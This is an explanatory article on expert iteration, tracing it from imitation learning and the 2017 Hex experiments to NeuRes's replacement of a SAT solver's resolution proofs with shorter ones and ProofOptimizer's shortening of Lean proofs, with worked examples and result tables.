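# Expert iteration beyond a teacher's solutions, and the risk of drift from verified ground truth

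## What is expert iteration?

Expert iteration is a method for training a machine-learning model on solutions better than those it usually produces. A search guided by the model, or repeated sampling from it, finds improved solutions. The model trains on these, and the updated model then helps find the next ones. Researchers have applied the method to board games, mathematical proofs, computer programs and written reasoning. It extends an older and simpler method, imitation learning.

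### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, a model learns to copy a teacher, which may be a person, a program or a solver. The teacher supplies examples of what to do in many situations, and training adjusts the model until its choices match the teacher's. This works well when a good teacher exists, but the model learns only from the teacher's behaviour, so the teacher's quality normally limits it.

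The limit shows in the theory. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $J(\pi)$ for the total cost that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) runs up over $T$ steps, and $\pi^*$ for the teacher's policy. If the copy departs from the teacher with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the teacher visits, then

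$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The bound grows with the square of the number of steps because errors compound. One wrong step can take the copy into situations that the teacher's examples never covered, where it is likely to go wrong again. Over 50 steps with a 1% error rate, the bound allows 25 extra units of cost, compared with half a unit if errors simply added up.

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the teacher labels each situation the learner reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the labels gathered so far. If the teacher can recover quickly from any single mistake, the extra cost then grows roughly in proportion to $T$. Both guarantees still use the teacher's cost as their baseline. A copy could do better than its teacher under either guarantee, but nothing in the training pushes it to.

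### The algorithm of 2017

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, added a step that improves the teacher itself. Their algorithm has two parts. The apprentice is a neural network that looks at a game position and immediately gives a probability for each move. The expert is a tree search, a program that explores many possible continuations before it settles on a move. The search is strong but slow, and it works on one position at a time; the network is fast and carries over what it has learned to positions it has never met. One round goes as follows:

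1. The current apprentice plays games against itself, which yields a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position, and the result of the search becomes the training target for that position.
3. A new apprentice trains to reproduce these targets. This is ordinary imitation learning.
4. The new apprentice takes over as the guide for the search, which makes a stronger expert for the next round.

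The fourth step needs some explaining, because it is not obvious that a search guided by a network should be better than the network. The search in question is Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good a move is by simulating many games that begin with it. At each branch it follows the move with the highest score

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $n(s)$ counts visits to position $s$, $n(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried move $a$ there, and $r(s,a)$ is the sum of the rewards that followed. The first term favours moves that have done well so far and the second favours moves that the search has hardly tried. Anthony and colleagues added a third term, $w\,\hat{\pi}(a|s)/(n(s,a)+1)$, in which $\hat{\pi}(a|s)$ is the apprentice's probability for the move and $w$ is a fixed weight. Early on, this bonus steers the search towards moves that the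 network rates highly. As $n(s,a)$ grows the bonus fades and the simulated results take over. The search therefore starts from the network's ranking of the moves and corrects it where the simulations disagree.

How much the apprentice improves in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the current apprentice and how accurately the next apprentice imitates it. The expert's advantage limits the possible gain, so if the search finds nothing better than the network's own choice, the next apprentice has nothing new to learn.

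Tree search takes up most of the running time, so Anthony and colleagues also built an online version that pools the data from successive rounds instead of discarding it. They note that without the expert-improvement step, this version reduces to DAgger, which learns to copy a fixed teacher.

### The Hex experiments

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, using a 9×9 board. In Hex, two players place stones on a grid of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. The first teacher was plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network.

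They first trained a network only to imitate the search, using 100,000 of its moves and then three further batches of 100,000 gathered in the DAgger manner. The extra batches raised the network's strength by 120 points on the Elo scale used in chess, a lead that means winning about two games in three. Without any lookahead, the final network won 87 of 162 games (54%) against the search, which is too close to half to tell which was stronger. Matching the search is about as much as imitation can be expected to achieve.

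Then they put the network inside the search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain one. Consulting the network halves the search's speed, but doubling the plain search's simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

With the full loop running, later apprentices comfortably outperformed experts from earlier in training. A network choosing moves without search was therefore stronger than a search that had earlier been used to train it. The loop also produced stronger networks faster than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a network directly from the results of its games. Both methods started from the same imitation network, and the comparison averaged five training runs.

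The final agent, which also used a network to estimate who was winning, played MoHex 1.0. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009, helped by a hand-built theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves. The new agent won 75.3% of games when both programs ran 10,000 iterations per move, 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and its parallel solver switched on. If the last match ran to 162 games, as the 100,000-iteration match did, 55.6% would mean 90 wins to 72, a result two equal players could well produce by luck. A stronger program, MoHex 2.0, already existed, but Anthony and colleagues could not obtain it and did not claim to have beaten the best Hex player of the day.

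The AI company DeepMind independently developed the same idea on a far larger scale. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a Go program that began with random play and alternated between search and retraining. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Anthony and colleagues estimated that its training took about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. It also replaced the old expert only after a new one had defeated it, a safeguard that Anthony and colleagues had left out because it required too much computation.

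### Sampling in place of search

Most versions of expert iteration for language models drop the tree search, because a written solution can continue in a practically unlimited number of ways, whereas a Hex position offers at most 81 moves. Instead, the model writes several solutions to each problem, a check discards those that fail, and the model fine-tunes on the rest (trains further from an already trained state). The cycle then repeats.

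*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. A six-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning before answering each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to the known correct answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, the model answered 72.5% correctly, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration but note that their "expert", unlike the one in expert iteration, is fixed. It is the comparison with the known answer, which doesn't change as the model improves. This comparison doesn't check the reasoning itself, so faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer also enters the training data.

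Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran the loop on larger models. For each problem the model produced 32 solutions in mathematics or 64 in programming. A solution passed if its final answer matched the known one or if its code passed the test cases, and at most ten solutions per problem went into training, so that easy problems would not crowd out hard ones. Training then maximised

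$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\right],$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ a sampled solution, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to that solution, and $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the solution passed and 0 if it failed. Failed solutions drop out of the average, and training raises the probability of the others. The filter now does the work that tree search did in Hex. Take a model that solves some problem in one attempt out of ten. In 32 independent attempts it will find at least one correct solution about 97% of the time, and it then trains on its successes alone.

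Singh and colleagues found that repeated rounds worked slightly better than one large round on a benchmark of competition mathematics. A single round with three times as many sampled solutions per problem reached 40.3%, while rounds of ordinary size reached 41% after the second and 41.9% after the third.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closely related to expert iteration and also rewards a model for outputs that pass an automatic check. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a frequent choice for fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues explain that standard reinforcement learning updates the model continuously and always samples from the latest version, whereas their loop samples a whole dataset from one frozen version before training begins. This makes their loop easier to run with very large models.

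Expert iteration is still used. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), a theorem-proving model revises its last failed proof until one passes or the budget runs out. The successful revisions become training data, so the model trains on repairing the mistakes it currently makes. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications of programs. Over three rounds, the model made 12,225 attempts, each with several chances at repair, and 4,960 passed.

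### Targets, ground truth and checks

The literature often uses one name for both the training target and the ground truth. The training target is the particular solution that the model learns to reproduce for a given problem. The ground truth is the standard that makes a solution correct, such as the rules of a game or of a logic.

Suppose we want to prove that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$. A teacher might treat even and odd $n$ separately. Another proof factors the expression as $n(n+1)$ and uses the fact that one of two neighbouring numbers must be even. Both proofs are valid by the laws of arithmetic, but training a model to imitate the teacher's proof penalizes it for writing the other one, because imitation measures how closely the output matches the teacher's proof, not whether it is valid.

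In the Hex experiments, too, agreement with the teacher seemed a poor guide to how well a network played. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the move the search chose and another on the share of simulations the search gave to each move. The two failed to predict the chosen move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of positions, but the second network was about 50 Elo points stronger.

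*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses "ground-truth proofs" to mean proofs that people wrote. *Learning Better Representations From Less Data For Propositional Satisfiability* (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) replaces a teacher's proofs with a model's shorter ones and calls the replacements "the new ground truth". Each replacement changes the training target but not the rules of logic that both proofs must obey, even though the second usage implies that the ground truth itself has changed.

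An external verifier checks solutions independently of the model being trained. It can use known answers or test cases, though each checks only part of a solution. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, lets people or models write proofs that a computer can check in full. Lean's reference manual describes a small core program, the kernel, that only checks proofs. The kernel also checks proofs built by automation, so a bug in the automation does not make a false proof acceptable. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), for instance, a model samples four simplifications of each proof and the Lean compiler removes the invalid ones. Some systems combine different kinds of checks. For example, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) requires a correct final answer and then has a language model grade the reasoning.

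Drift is movement of the training targets or the model's outputs away from the ground truth, or from what the check was meant to capture, while the training signal stays level or rises. For example, a model would be drifting if its reasoning got worse each round while its final answers still matched the key, and its score would not reveal the problem. "Drift" can also mean distance from the starting model, which can grow large even if the model remains correct. Singh and colleagues limit this second kind of drift by fine-tuning the original model afresh in every round.

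Expert iteration deliberately changes its training targets as it runs, because with fixed targets the model would only learn to copy them. This raises the questions of when the model surpasses its teacher and what keeps its solutions correct.

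## How does a model's shorter proof replace its teacher's?

In propositional logic, a program can check each proof and count its steps, so it is easy to see when a model's proof improves on its teacher's. The neural network in *NeuRes*, short for "neural resolution" (Ghanem, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024), first imitates a conventional solver's proofs, then trains on its own proofs wherever they are shorter. By the end of training, it had shortened about nine in ten of the solver's proofs, reducing the total number of steps across the whole set by almost a third.

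### Satisfiability and resolution

NeuRes works on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable. Such a formula combines true-or-false variables, and it is satisfiable if some assignment of values to them makes the whole formula true. SAT solvers, the programs that decide this, are used in software verification, planning and mathematical proof search.

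Solvers normally work with formulas as sets of clauses. A clause is a group of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. If numbers stand for variables, the clause {1, ¬2} means that variable 1 is true or variable 2 is false. An assignment satisfies the formula when it makes at least one literal true in every clause. A fast conversion can put any Boolean formula in this form without changing whether it is satisfiable.

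The two possible answers are not equally easy to justify. To show that a formula is satisfiable, a solver can simply present an assignment that works. To show that a formula is unsatisfiable, it has to rule out every assignment, and a formula with 40 variables has about 1.1 trillion of them. A proof avoids going through them one by one. NeuRes builds its proofs from a single rule of inference, resolution:

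$$\frac{C_1 \cup \{x\} \qquad C_2 \cup \{\neg x\}}{C_1 \cup C_2}$$

The two clauses above the line contain the variable $x$ with opposite signs, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ stand for the rest of each clause. If $x$ is false, something in $C_1$ must be true. If $x$ is true, something in $C_2$ must be true. Either way, the clause below the line holds.

A resolution proof repeats this step, adding each new clause to the set, until it reaches the empty clause. The empty clause has no literal that could be true, so no assignment satisfies it. Earlier clauses imply each new one, so no assignment can satisfy the original formula either.

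Resolution proofs are easy to check but can be very long. Many solvers produce more compact proofs, which can take longer to check than they took to find. Checking matters because SAT solvers are complicated programs with a documented history of bugs, and the annual SAT competition has required certificates for some answers since 2013. A method that shortens resolution proofs would therefore be useful even if it solved no formula that other solvers could not.

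### Two proofs of one contradiction

Take the formula with the four clauses {1, 2}, {1, ¬2}, {¬1, 3} and {¬1, ¬3}. If variable 1 is false, the first two clauses require variable 2 to be both true and false. If variable 1 is true, the last two make the same impossible demand of variable 3. The formula is unsatisfiable, and both of these proofs establish it:

| Step | Longer proof | Shorter proof |
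|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} and {¬1, 3} give {2, 3} | {1, 2} and {1, ¬2} give {1} |
| 2 | {1, ¬2} and {¬1, 3} give {¬2, 3} | {¬1, 3} and {¬1, ¬3} give {¬1} |
| 3 | {2, 3} and {¬2, 3} give {3} | {1} and {¬1} give the empty clause |
| 4 | {1, 2} and {¬1, ¬3} give {2, ¬3} | |
| 5 | {1, ¬2} and {¬1, ¬3} give {¬2, ¬3} | |
| 6 | {2, ¬3} and {¬2, ¬3} give {¬3} | |
| 7 | {3} and {¬3} give the empty clause | |

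The longer proof eliminates variable 1 first, which takes four steps because two clauses contain it and two contain its negation. It then has to eliminate variable 2 twice. The shorter proof eliminates variables 2 and 3 while each still appears in only two clauses.

No proof of this formula can have fewer than three steps. The last step must combine two single-literal clauses with opposite signs, and the formula contains no single-literal clauses, so deriving each of the two takes at least one step.

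Unnecessary steps in a proof are easy to overlook. The conference slides of Ghanem and colleagues illustrate resolution with a valid five-step proof from the clauses {A, ¬B, C}, {B, C, D}, {¬A, ¬B}, {¬C} and {¬D}, but four steps are enough. Combining the first and third clauses gives {¬B, C}, and combining that with the second gives {C, D}. Combining this with {¬C} and then {¬D} gives the empty clause.

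### How the network chooses a step

NeuRes builds on NeuroSAT, the network introduced in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018). NeuroSAT learned from one bit per formula, indicating whether the formula was satisfiable. When it predicted "satisfiable", its developers could almost always recover a working assignment from the network's internal activity. It gave no proof for unsatisfiable formulas. NeuRes keeps NeuroSAT's way of representing formulas and adds a part that picks resolution steps.

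The representation is a graph with a node for each clause and each literal. Each clause is linked to its literals, and each literal is linked to its negation. The network gives each node a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors over 32 rounds in which neighbouring nodes exchange information. A clause's vector then reflects its own literals and its place among the other clauses.

At each step of a proof, the network scores every ordered pair of clauses. In slightly simplified notation, the score for clauses $i$ and $j$ is

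$$S_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad q_i = W_Q[h_t, e_i], \qquad k_j = W_K e_j,$$

where $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the clauses' vectors, $h_t$ is the network's internal state at step $t$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices that training adjusts, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The program applies resolution to the highest-scoring pair, adds the resulting clause to the graph and starts the next step.

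Many pairs of clauses have no variable with opposite signs, so resolution cannot combine them. The program masks these pairs, removing them from the grid of scores before it chooses. In the example, all six pairs of the original clauses are legal. Once the network has derived {1}, the mask excludes the pair {1} and {1, 2}, because neither clause contains the negation of a literal in the other. It still allows {1} with {¬1, 3}.

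The mask keeps each step legal but does not favor shorter proofs. Of the six legal opening moves in the example, two belong to the three-step proof and four to the seven-step proof, and the scores determine which one is chosen. Any run that reaches the empty clause has produced a valid proof, however poor the scores, so the method can accept the network's proofs without using the teacher to check them.

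Ghanem and colleagues tried two ways of choosing pairs that need less computation. One picks a clause and then a partner for it. The other picks a variable first and considers only the clauses that contain it. On new formulas, the first proved 37.33% of cases and the second 60.5%, against 95.2% when the network scored all pairs together. Updating every clause's vector after each new clause mattered even more, since the full design proved only 25.38% without these updates. But scoring all pairs takes a lot of computation. The grid of pairs has 10,000 cells for a set of 100 clauses, and 250,000 after 400 steps.

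NeuRes can also handle satisfiable formulas. At every step, a second part of the network proposes a truth value for each variable, and the program checks whether this assignment satisfies the formula. The run ends when the check succeeds, the proof reaches the empty clause, or the run reaches its step limit. Replacement applies only to proofs, since a formula's satisfying assignments all have the same length.

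### Learning from the solver's proofs

The teacher was BooleForce, a conventional SAT solver. It supplied a resolution proof for every unsatisfiable formula in the training set, and the network learned to reproduce the solver's choice of clauses at each step. For a target proof of $T$ steps, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,T-t}\,\log p_\theta(y_t).$$

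Here $y_t$ is the pair of clauses that the target combines at step $t$, $p_\theta(y_t)$ is the probability the network assigns to that pair, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The loss is low when the network assigns high probability to these pairs.

The factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives later steps more weight, on the reasoning that a formula becomes easier to solve as useful clauses accumulate. The first step of a seven-step proof still counts for 94% as much as the last, but in a 400-step proof it counts for only about 2% as much.

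During this training, the program follows the target proof at every step, even when the network scores another pair higher, so the network receives only the sets of clauses that arise along that proof. The loss has no term for proof length, though it is divided by $T$ to average over the steps.

### The replacement rule

In early experiments, Ghanem and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes wrote a shorter proof than the one it had trained on. BooleForce doesn't guarantee the shortest possible proof, so its output left room for improvement. They turned the observation into a training procedure:

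1. Run the network on a training formula and let it choose every step itself.
2. If it reaches the empty clause, compare the length of its proof with that of the current target.
3. If the network's proof is shorter, store it as the new target. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Train on the stored target with the same loss as before, and repeat the procedure as training continues.

Suppose BooleForce supplied the seven-step proof above, and the network, run without guidance, finds the three-step one. Because it is shorter, the network's proof becomes the target. The loss now has three terms instead of seven, and the first term concerns a different pair of clauses. If the network gave a probability of 0.1 to the old opening pair and 0.6 to the new one, the unweighted loss on the opening step drops from 2.30 to 0.51. Training now raises the probability of the better opening, which it had been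 lowering before the replacement.

A new proof replaces the current target only if it is shorter, even when that target is already a replacement. Suppose the current target has three steps and a later run on the same formula gives a five-step proof. The target stays at three steps, even though the new proof is shorter than the solver's original. Comparing each new proof with the original instead would let the target grow from three steps to five.

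It follows that the total length of the targets cannot rise. Write $|P_i^{(k)}|$ for the length of the target for formula $i$ after $k$ rounds and $|Q_i^{(k)}|$ for the length of the network's next proof, counting a failed run as infinitely long. The rule then amounts to

$$|P_i^{(k+1)}| = \min\left(|P_i^{(k)}|,\; |Q_i^{(k)}|\right) \leq |P_i^{(k)}|.$$

No target proof gets longer, so the total length of the targets never increases. Each replacement removes at least one step, and a proof cannot have negative length, so replacements must eventually stop.

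This property comes from how proofs are stored and replaced, so it would hold for any network, even an untrained one. The total may not fall at all if the network finds no shorter proofs, and replacements can stop long before the proofs reach their minimum length. The inequality also doesn't constrain the network's performance on new formulas, which could get worse while the stored proofs stayed just as short. Only an experiment can show whether training on shorter proofs makes a better prover.

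In the Hex experiments, tree search found better moves than the network did on its own. NeuRes has no such search. Its network takes the highest-scoring step each time, and each run gives one proof. The improvement comes from keeping the shortest proof found so far for every formula and training on it. A network that usually writes longer proofs than its teacher can still contribute, because only its occasional shorter ones are kept.

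*Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (2021) describes an earlier neural prover that also trained on its own proofs but selected them differently. It worked in first-order logic, a richer logic that can make statements about all objects of some kind. After every successful search, the clauses in the finished proof served as positive examples for the network, while failed searches contributed nothing. In NeuRes, the training formulas already have valid proofs, so a new proof has to be shorter as well as valid to enter the training data.

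### What replacement changed

The main experiment trained on 8,000 unsatisfiable formulas, each with 10 to 40 variables. They came from the same random generator as NeuroSAT's formulas, a generator not designed for any one application. Testing used 10,000 new formulas of the same kind. A test run counted as a failure if it exceeded four times the length of the teacher's proof, a limit that prevented the network from succeeding by deriving clauses almost at random. Training went through the data 50 times and took about six days on one graphics processor.

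Ghanem and colleagues also report how often the network could shorten the teacher's proofs after imitation alone, when those proofs had remained the targets throughout. This gives a baseline for the effect of replacement:

| Measure | Imitation only | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's training proofs shortened | 17.82% | 90.08% |
| Average reduction among shortened proofs | 23.55% | 33.51% |
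| Largest reduction of one proof | 86.11% | 86.11% |
| Reduction in total length of training proofs | 3.07% | 31.85% |
| New formulas proved | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| Average length on new formulas, relative to the teacher's proofs | 1.67 | 1.15 |

The imitation-only network also shortened about 18% of the teacher's proofs on new formulas, so it had not just memorised a few lucky cases. But the total reduction was only 3.07%, which is what applying the replacement rule once would have achieved.

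Most of the shortening came from repeated reductions. The rule shortened one proof 23 times, and the average number of reductions was 6.6. Each shorter proof changed what the network trained on, and the retrained network then found further reductions. One published example went from 20 steps to 10, and Ghanem and colleagues mention others that went from about 800 steps to about 400.

If long and short proofs had shrunk by the same percentage, the total reduction with replacement would have been about 30% (90.08% of proofs, each shorter by 33.51%). The actual reduction was slightly higher, so longer proofs must have shrunk by somewhat more than average. For the imitation-only network, the same calculation gives 4.2%, but the actual reduction was only 3.07%, so its savings fell more heavily on shorter proofs. Repeated replacement seems to have shortened long proofs that a network trained by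 imitation could rarely improve.

On 10,000 formulas that were not used in training, the network went from proving 95.2% to proving 100%, to the precision reported, and its proofs went from 67% longer than the teacher's to 15% longer. The network must therefore have learned something general about writing shorter proofs.

The comparison of lengths may understate the gain because it includes only formulas that the network proved. The figure of 1.67 leaves out the 4.8% of formulas on which the imitation-only network failed, while the figure of 1.15 includes all of them. Counting each of those failures at the limit of four times the teacher's length would raise 1.67 to about 1.78.

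The exact numbers call for some caution. Ghanem and colleagues give no error bars, citing their computing budget, so it is hard to tell how much the results would vary if they trained the network again. They reported a reduction of about 23% in the abstract of an earlier version of the paper and 31.85% in the published one. Another run might give a different figure, but the difference between 18% and 90% of proofs shortened is far too large for this to threaten the main finding.

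### What the network surpassed

The proofs in the revised training set take 31.85% fewer steps than the teacher's proofs of the same 8,000 formulas. On new formulas, however, the network's ordinary proofs are still 15% longer than the teacher's on average.

These two results are compatible because each stored proof is the shortest of many attempts, including the teacher's, while a test proof comes from a single attempt with no fallback. A network can therefore shorten the stored proofs through repeated attempts and still write a longer proof than its teacher when it gets only one.

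Ghanem and colleagues obtained shorter proofs than the teacher's on new formulas by changing how they ran the network. The program normally scores every pair and uses only the best, which wastes most of the calculation. They let it apply the three highest-scoring steps after each scoring. Once the run reached the empty clause, the program traced the proof backwards and removed every clause the proof did not use.

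The four-clause example shows how this can help. Suppose the three best pairs at the start give {1}, {¬1} and {2, 3}. The network scores the pairs again and combines {1} with {¬1} to reach the empty clause. Pruning then removes {2, 3}, leaving the three-step proof after only two rounds of scoring.

The researchers tested this on formulas with exactly 40 variables, using a network that had trained on 8,000 satisfiable formulas as well as 8,000 unsatisfiable ones:

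| Steps applied after each scoring | Proof length relative to the teacher's | Rounds of scoring relative to the teacher's proof length | All formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 100.0% |

With three steps at a time, the finished proofs were 43% shorter than the teacher's. Pruning accounts for much of this. For every step in the teacher's proof, the program ran 0.49 rounds of three steps each and so derived about 1.47 clauses. Only 0.57 remained at the end, which means it discarded roughly six in ten. The single-step proofs were not pruned, as their identical figures for length and rounds (both 1.15) confirm. Some of their extra 15% may therefore be unused clauses, and pruning those proofs too would have made the comparison fairer. The 43% reduction came from combining the network with a wider search and a pruning program,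 not from the network's single best choices.

The teacher also remains much faster. Averaged over satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas with 40 variables, BooleForce took 4.5 milliseconds per formula. NeuRes took 28.7 milliseconds with three steps at a time and 45.15 with one. The average hides a sharp split:

| Solver | Satisfiable formulas | Unsatisfiable formulas |
|---|---|---|
| BooleForce | 4 ms | 5 ms |
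| NeuRes, three steps at a time | 3 ms | 54.4 ms |
| NeuRes, one step at a time | 2.3 ms | 88 ms |

NeuRes was slightly faster than its teacher, BooleForce, on satisfiable formulas, but it took 11 to 18 times as long on unsatisfiable ones, where it has to write a proof. BooleForce ran as a C program and NeuRes as a Python prototype, so better engineering would probably narrow the gap, though NeuRes would still have to score a growing grid of clause pairs.

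NeuRes outperformed NeuroSAT on 40-variable formulas, finding a satisfying assignment for 96.8% of the satisfiable ones, against NeuroSAT's 70%. It also proved 99.6% of the unsatisfiable ones. The two networks are almost the same size, but NeuRes trained on 16,000 formulas, whereas NeuroSAT needed millions. Ghanem and colleagues attribute the difference to training on full proofs and assignments, which carry far more information than a yes-or-no label.

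The experiments provide no evidence that the network can solve formulas that BooleForce cannot. BooleForce had already solved the training formulas, and the test limit for an unsatisfiable formula depends on the length of BooleForce's proof. Ghanem and colleagues do not claim to outperform industrial solvers, and they describe the gap between neural networks and conventional solvers as still large. They see more promise in combining the two, with networks guiding fast conventional programs or shortening the proofs those programs produce.

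## Does the replacement work for longer proofs, programs and written reasoning?

Resolution proofs are unusually easy to check and measure. Researchers have also tried forms of replacement on proofs in Lean, programs that generate integer sequences and step-by-step written reasoning. Their models learned to write shorter solutions in all three settings, but some solutions were checked much more thoroughly than others. Lean checks each new proof in full, while a sequence program only has to reproduce a finite list of numbers and written reasoning only has to end in the right answer.

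### Rewriting proofs in Lean

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a prover for any valid proof, whatever its length, and the proofs can become very long. Seed-Prover, one such system, proved the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean, about 16 times as much text as the informal proof. *ProofOptimizer* presents a 7-billion-parameter language model that shortens such proofs.

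Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a teacher more than four times as large as the student, wrote the original proofs. The researchers extracted small theorems from outlines of longer proofs, and the teacher proved 145,000 of them. Its proofs averaged 334 tokens, the words and symbols that a program splits Lean code into.

NeuRes wrote each proof from scratch, but this model starts from an existing one. The teacher's proof is therefore the input, and only a shorter proof can become the training target. One round goes as follows:

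1. The model writes four simplifications of each current proof.
2. Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the program keeps the shortest valid proof, which may be the current one.
3. If this proof is at least 20% shorter than the current one, the two form a training example, with the longer proof as input and the shorter as target.
4. The model trains on these examples, and the shortest proofs become the current proofs for the next round.

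Suppose the teacher's proof has 200 tokens and the first round yields one of 170. The new proof replaces the old one, but the pair doesn't become a training example because the new proof is only 15% shorter. The threshold is 20%, which keeps the model from learning mostly trivial edits. If the next round finds a proof of 120 tokens, the model trains on rewriting both the 170-token proof and the teacher's original 200-token proof as the 120-token one. The second is a larger reduction than the model has yet made in one attempt.

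### Results of three rounds

The researchers tested the model on 194 Goedel-Prover proofs from miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, and 75 from PutnamBench, which draws on a harder university competition. They measured the reduction from $k$ attempts as

$$\text{red@}k = \max_{i \leq k} \frac{|p| - \ell_i}{|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the original proof. For a valid attempt, $\ell_i$ is the length of the new proof or of the original, whichever is shorter. For an invalid attempt, it is the original length, so the attempt counts as no reduction. The reported figures average this over all the proofs in a benchmark.

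Red@1 is the average reduction from one attempt, and red@32 is the average reduction from the best of 32. Suppose three attempts at shortening a 100-token proof give a valid proof of 60 tokens, a valid proof of 90 tokens and an invalid proof of 40 tokens. The reductions are 40%, 10% and 0%, because an invalid proof counts as no reduction. Red@1 is their average, 16.7%, and red@3 is the largest, 40%.

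| Model | miniF2F red@1 | miniF2F red@32 | PutnamBench red@1 | PutnamBench red@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before expert iteration | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| After round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
| After round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| After round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning after round 2 | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |

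All these figures exclude the savings from a simple clean-up program that had already removed commands with no effect.

Every round improved every measure, though the gain in miniF2F red@1 shrank from 15.8 points in the first round to 3.9 in the third. Before expert iteration, the model's best of 32 attempts already shortened proofs more (56.2%) than a single attempt by the fully trained model (49.0%). Much of the training therefore taught the model to produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. But red@32 also rose by 16 points, so the best proofs became shorter too.

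Long proofs were shortened much less. Single attempts by the trained model shortened the miniF2F proofs by 49.0% on average, but their mean length fell only 20%, from 302 tokens to 241, which can happen only if the longer proofs shrank by a smaller share. In NeuRes, by contrast, replacement slightly favoured long proofs. Rewriting a long Lean proof leaves more room for error, and a single error invalidates the whole proof. Lean accepted 63.2% of the model's attempts on miniF2F but only 26.8% on PutnamBench, where the proofs were more than four times as long.

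### Reinforcement learning on the same task

The researchers also took the model from the end of round two and continued with reinforcement learning. The published reward for rewriting proof $x$ as proof $y$ is $(|y|-|x|)/|x|$, which is negative whenever the new proof is shorter. Its sign appears to be reversed. The intended reward is presumably the share of the proof that the model removes,

$$R(x,y) = \frac{|x|-|y|}{|x|},$$

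with a reward of zero for an invalid or longer proof. The model wrote eight versions of each proof, and training favoured those that earned more than the group's average.

For a single attempt, reinforcement learning worked much better than a third round of expert iteration. It raised MiniF2F red@1 from 45.1% to 63.6%, compared with 49.0% for expert iteration. With 32 attempts, expert iteration did slightly better, reaching 72.3% compared with 70.9% for reinforcement learning. On PutnamBench, reinforcement learning lowered red@32 from 24.7% to 21.1%, so the model's best attempts were worse than before this training.

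The researchers attribute this to diversity loss, meaning that the model produces a narrower range of solutions as training concentrates on those already rewarded. If all 32 attempts are similar, the best is hardly better than the average. Reinforcement learning therefore suits a user who wants one quick rewrite, while expert iteration suits a user who can run many attempts and keep the shortest.

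Another experiment applied reinforcement learning to the test proofs themselves and reached a red@1 of 72.5% on miniF2F. This is a legitimate way to shorten a given set of proofs, because Lean still checks the results and the model never sees a human solution. However, the score does not measure how well the model would shorten new proofs.

### Repeated shortening without further training

*ProofOptimizer* achieved its largest reductions in proof length by applying the replacement rule after training had ended, without changing the model. In each of six rounds, the model wrote 64 versions of a proof, and the shortest valid one became the next input. Two more rounds used 1,024 versions each, for a total of 2,432 attempts per proof.

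The average miniF2F proof shrank from 334 tokens to 75 (78%), and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 811 (45%). The average reduction per proof was larger, at 87.9% for miniF2F and 57.2% for PutnamBench, again because long proofs were harder to shorten.

These figures reflect the combined effect of the clean-up program, the training and a great deal of search, so they don't isolate the effect of expert iteration. Comparing models given the same number of attempts is a better way to measure that effect. On miniF2F, for example, red@32 rose from 56.2% to 72.3%.

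Another comparison measures the benefit of restarting from the best proof so far, with the total number of attempts held constant. Two rounds of 64 attempts shortened the miniF2F proofs by 80.2%, while one round of 128 attempts shortened them by 78.9%. On PutnamBench, the figures were 37.0% and 36.5%. Replacing the proof after the first round therefore helped only slightly.

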